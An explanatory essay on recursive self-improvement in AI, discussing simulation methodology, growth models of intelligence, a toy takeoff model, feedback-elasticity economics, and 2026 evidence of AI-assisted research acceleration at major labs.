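Suppose late improvers beat early ones in the ring-world experiment when both start from the same agent. That one case would refute the general claim that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent must already be that intelligent. It would also give researchers a mechanism to look for in larger systems.

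A toy result would not show how fast or how far real AI systems will improve. The designer chose the agent's memory, its supply of instructions and the difficulty of the patches, and different choices could make improvement take an hour or a century. The result also would not show how likely self-improvement is elsewhere. A designer who tries 50 worlds and sees self-improvement in one has shown that it can happen under that world's rules and that it did not happen under the other 49 sets.

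Philosophers of science have debated what such simulations can teach. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) discusses two apparently opposed views of the evolutionary simulations used in artificial life. One treats them as thought experiments run on a computer, and the other as realistic imitations of a natural system.

In a classic thought experiment, Galileo supposed that heavy stones fall faster than light ones. A light stone tied to a heavy one should then slow it down, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and should fall faster than both. A reader can find this contradiction by reasoning alone. In an opaque thought experiment, the conclusion also follows from the premises, but nobody can see how without investigating. Tierra's rules implied that a single flipped bit could create a parasite, but Ray discovered this by running the program.

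Beisbart (2021) traces philosophers' interest in the opacity of simulations to Paul Humphreys, who argued that the link between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque roughly because people cannot know all the steps of the computation. A successful run is therefore not enough to explain the result, and the experimenter has to remove or scramble parts of the simulated world to find out which ones matter. Yaeger and colleagues did this in PolyWorld when they repeated runs without natural selection.

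A computer simulation can also serve the same purpose as a thought experiment without providing the same kind of knowledge. *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* (El Skaf and Stuart, 2025) describes an earlier proposal that the two are sometimes "functionally, but not epistemically, substitutable". Galileo's reader understands why the assumption fails, but someone who watches an agent's score rise may not know why it rose.

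Pesonen, writing about simulations of scientific communities, distinguishes virtual experiments, which serve mainly to predict, from formalised thought experiments, which serve as arguments. The ring world is a formalised thought experiment, since its patches of food do not resemble a research laboratory. To use it for prediction, researchers would have to measure the same quantities in the ring world and in a real laboratory, such as the share of proposed changes that help, how often tests detect the helpful ones, and how quickly gains shrink when computing power stays fixed.

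### Growth models assume the improvement

Numerical growth models take it for granted that intelligence helps to produce more intelligence, and examine how the pace changes. A common form is

dI/dt = I^r,

where I is the level of intelligence, t is time, and r measures how strongly the present level affects the rate of improvement. Suppose I starts at 1. With r = 1, the solution is I = e^t, ordinary exponential growth. With r = 1.5, dividing both sides by I^1.5 and integrating gives t = 2 − 2/√I, so I = 1/(1 − t/2)². With r = 0.5, the same steps give I = (1 + t/2)².

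| Time | I when r = 0.5 | I when r = 1 | I when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | Diverges |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | – |

The difference is clearer in doubling times. When r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. When r = 0.5, the first takes 0.83 and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before, so the percentage growth rate falls even though I rises by more in each unit of time. When r = 1.5, the first takes 0.59 and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of data or electricity, must slow growth before then.

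The equation contains no proposer and no acceptance rule, so it can't be used to answer Mahoney's question. Intelligence also has no natural scale, although the equation assumes one. Reporting the logarithm of I instead of I turns the exponential curve into a straight line. If a laboratory's capability index rises steadily, the intelligence of its systems may be growing linearly or exponentially, depending on what one point on the index means.

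*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post from around 2022, discusses a related model borrowed from nuclear fission, in which each unit of intelligence gained leads to k more. With k = 0.8, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total never exceeds 5. With k = 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, and the first ten add up to about 26.

Data on training showed that models needed ever more compute and data for the same gain, so the post inferred that k was below 1 for progress from those two inputs alone. It warned that k could change with the level of intelligence, and it found little evidence on AI that improves algorithms. Later evidence from laboratories is mainly about such AI.

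### A model of jumps in ability

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, adds a search for better designs. Each point in an artificial landscape represents an algorithm, and the point's height, generally between 0 and 256, represents that algorithm's intelligence. At each step, the agent climbs to a higher neighbouring point if there is one, then searches the surrounding region and moves to the highest point it finds. The number of points it searches grows roughly with the square of its intelligence, so a better algorithm finds later improvements more easily. Its resources also grow by 0.1% per step, whatever it does.

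Nine of 14 runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step. In one run, the second of two jumps made the agent about 16 times as intelligent. In another, the agent's intelligence, excluding resource growth, rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in three steps and then stopped rising, so only the background growth that niplav had built in continued.

The model illustrates how an agent whose resources grow smoothly can advance suddenly when its search reaches a distant peak. But the agent is given the exact intelligence of every point it searches, a measurement that a real agent would have to find. Wang's model makes the same assumption. The landscape generator was designed to draw mountains, and niplav ran each setting only once. In a later comment, niplav wrote that they no longer endorsed the post very much and wanted to repeat the analysis with many more runs.

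### How strong the feedback has to be

Two METR researchers wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) with seven other economists and discussed it in a July 2026 METR note. The paper focuses on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It draws the influences between these quantities as a network and gives each link an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

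Suppose that 1% more capability produces 1.5% more research work, and that 1% more research work speeds up progress by 0.8%. In the growth equation, r would be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so relative growth would keep speeding up. If researchers did not have enough computing power for their experiments, extra work might help only half as much. The 0.8% would then fall to 0.4% and r to 0.6, so relative growth would slow down.

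According to METR's July note, the most uncertain link is how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. Acceleration might not last if data, compute or experiments became scarce, or if the new abilities were too specialised. The researchers found no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Earlier data could not settle how tightly compute limits research, because the answer depends on how one models the experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares two models using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, researchers' work can readily replace compute. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements, so more researchers help little without more compute.

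### Evidence from AI laboratories

The most direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on an index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

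Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

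OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although available compute had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

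In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. If the tasks that agents do worst delay the others, overall progress can rise much less than the average success rate.

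In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed an above-trend score for its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

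On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he meant AI that helps researchers with tasks such as designing architectures, generating training data and debugging later models. He did not claim that the loop runs by itself. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the interview covers work that the October report may have missed. However, more frequent releases do not establish that capability is rising faster, and the October figures remain the better evidence of that.

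Benchmarks may also exaggerate how useful agents are in research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with the laboratories' own records, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks put that length at 26.7 hours of human work in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies internal estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. These figures are compatible with some acceleration of research, because an agent that needs frequent correction can still save researchers time. But they are a reason for caution about METR's estimate for Anthropic, which relies heavily on tasks with clear answers.

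Public records of better algorithms had shown no comparable change by August. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) followed seven long-running problems, including data compression, the chess program Stockfish and training a small language model called nanoGPT. None showed a clear acceleration, even though language models contributed to two of the records. The laboratories may be finding improvements they do not publish, since Anthropic describes its compute multipliers as a competitive advantage. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also from August, reported that leading agents performed poorly at such research, but did not settle whether recursive self-improvement requires it.

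All of this evidence concerns assisted improvement under external tests. It is a reason to expect AI to accelerate AI development whether or not anyone builds Mahoney's toy, but it does not show whether an agent could supply its own standard and keep improving alone. ELITE and SelfSearch, the coding agents that search without a benchmark score, are more relevant to that question, but they start with a model trained on human knowledge.

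The laboratories could still use the toy experiment's controls. They could give some research teams last year's model and others the newest one, with the same compute and the same starting system to improve. If the teams with the newest model made more progress, that would be much better evidence than rising benchmark scores that successive models are better at improving AI, because benchmark scores also reflect new data, more computers and people's ideas.
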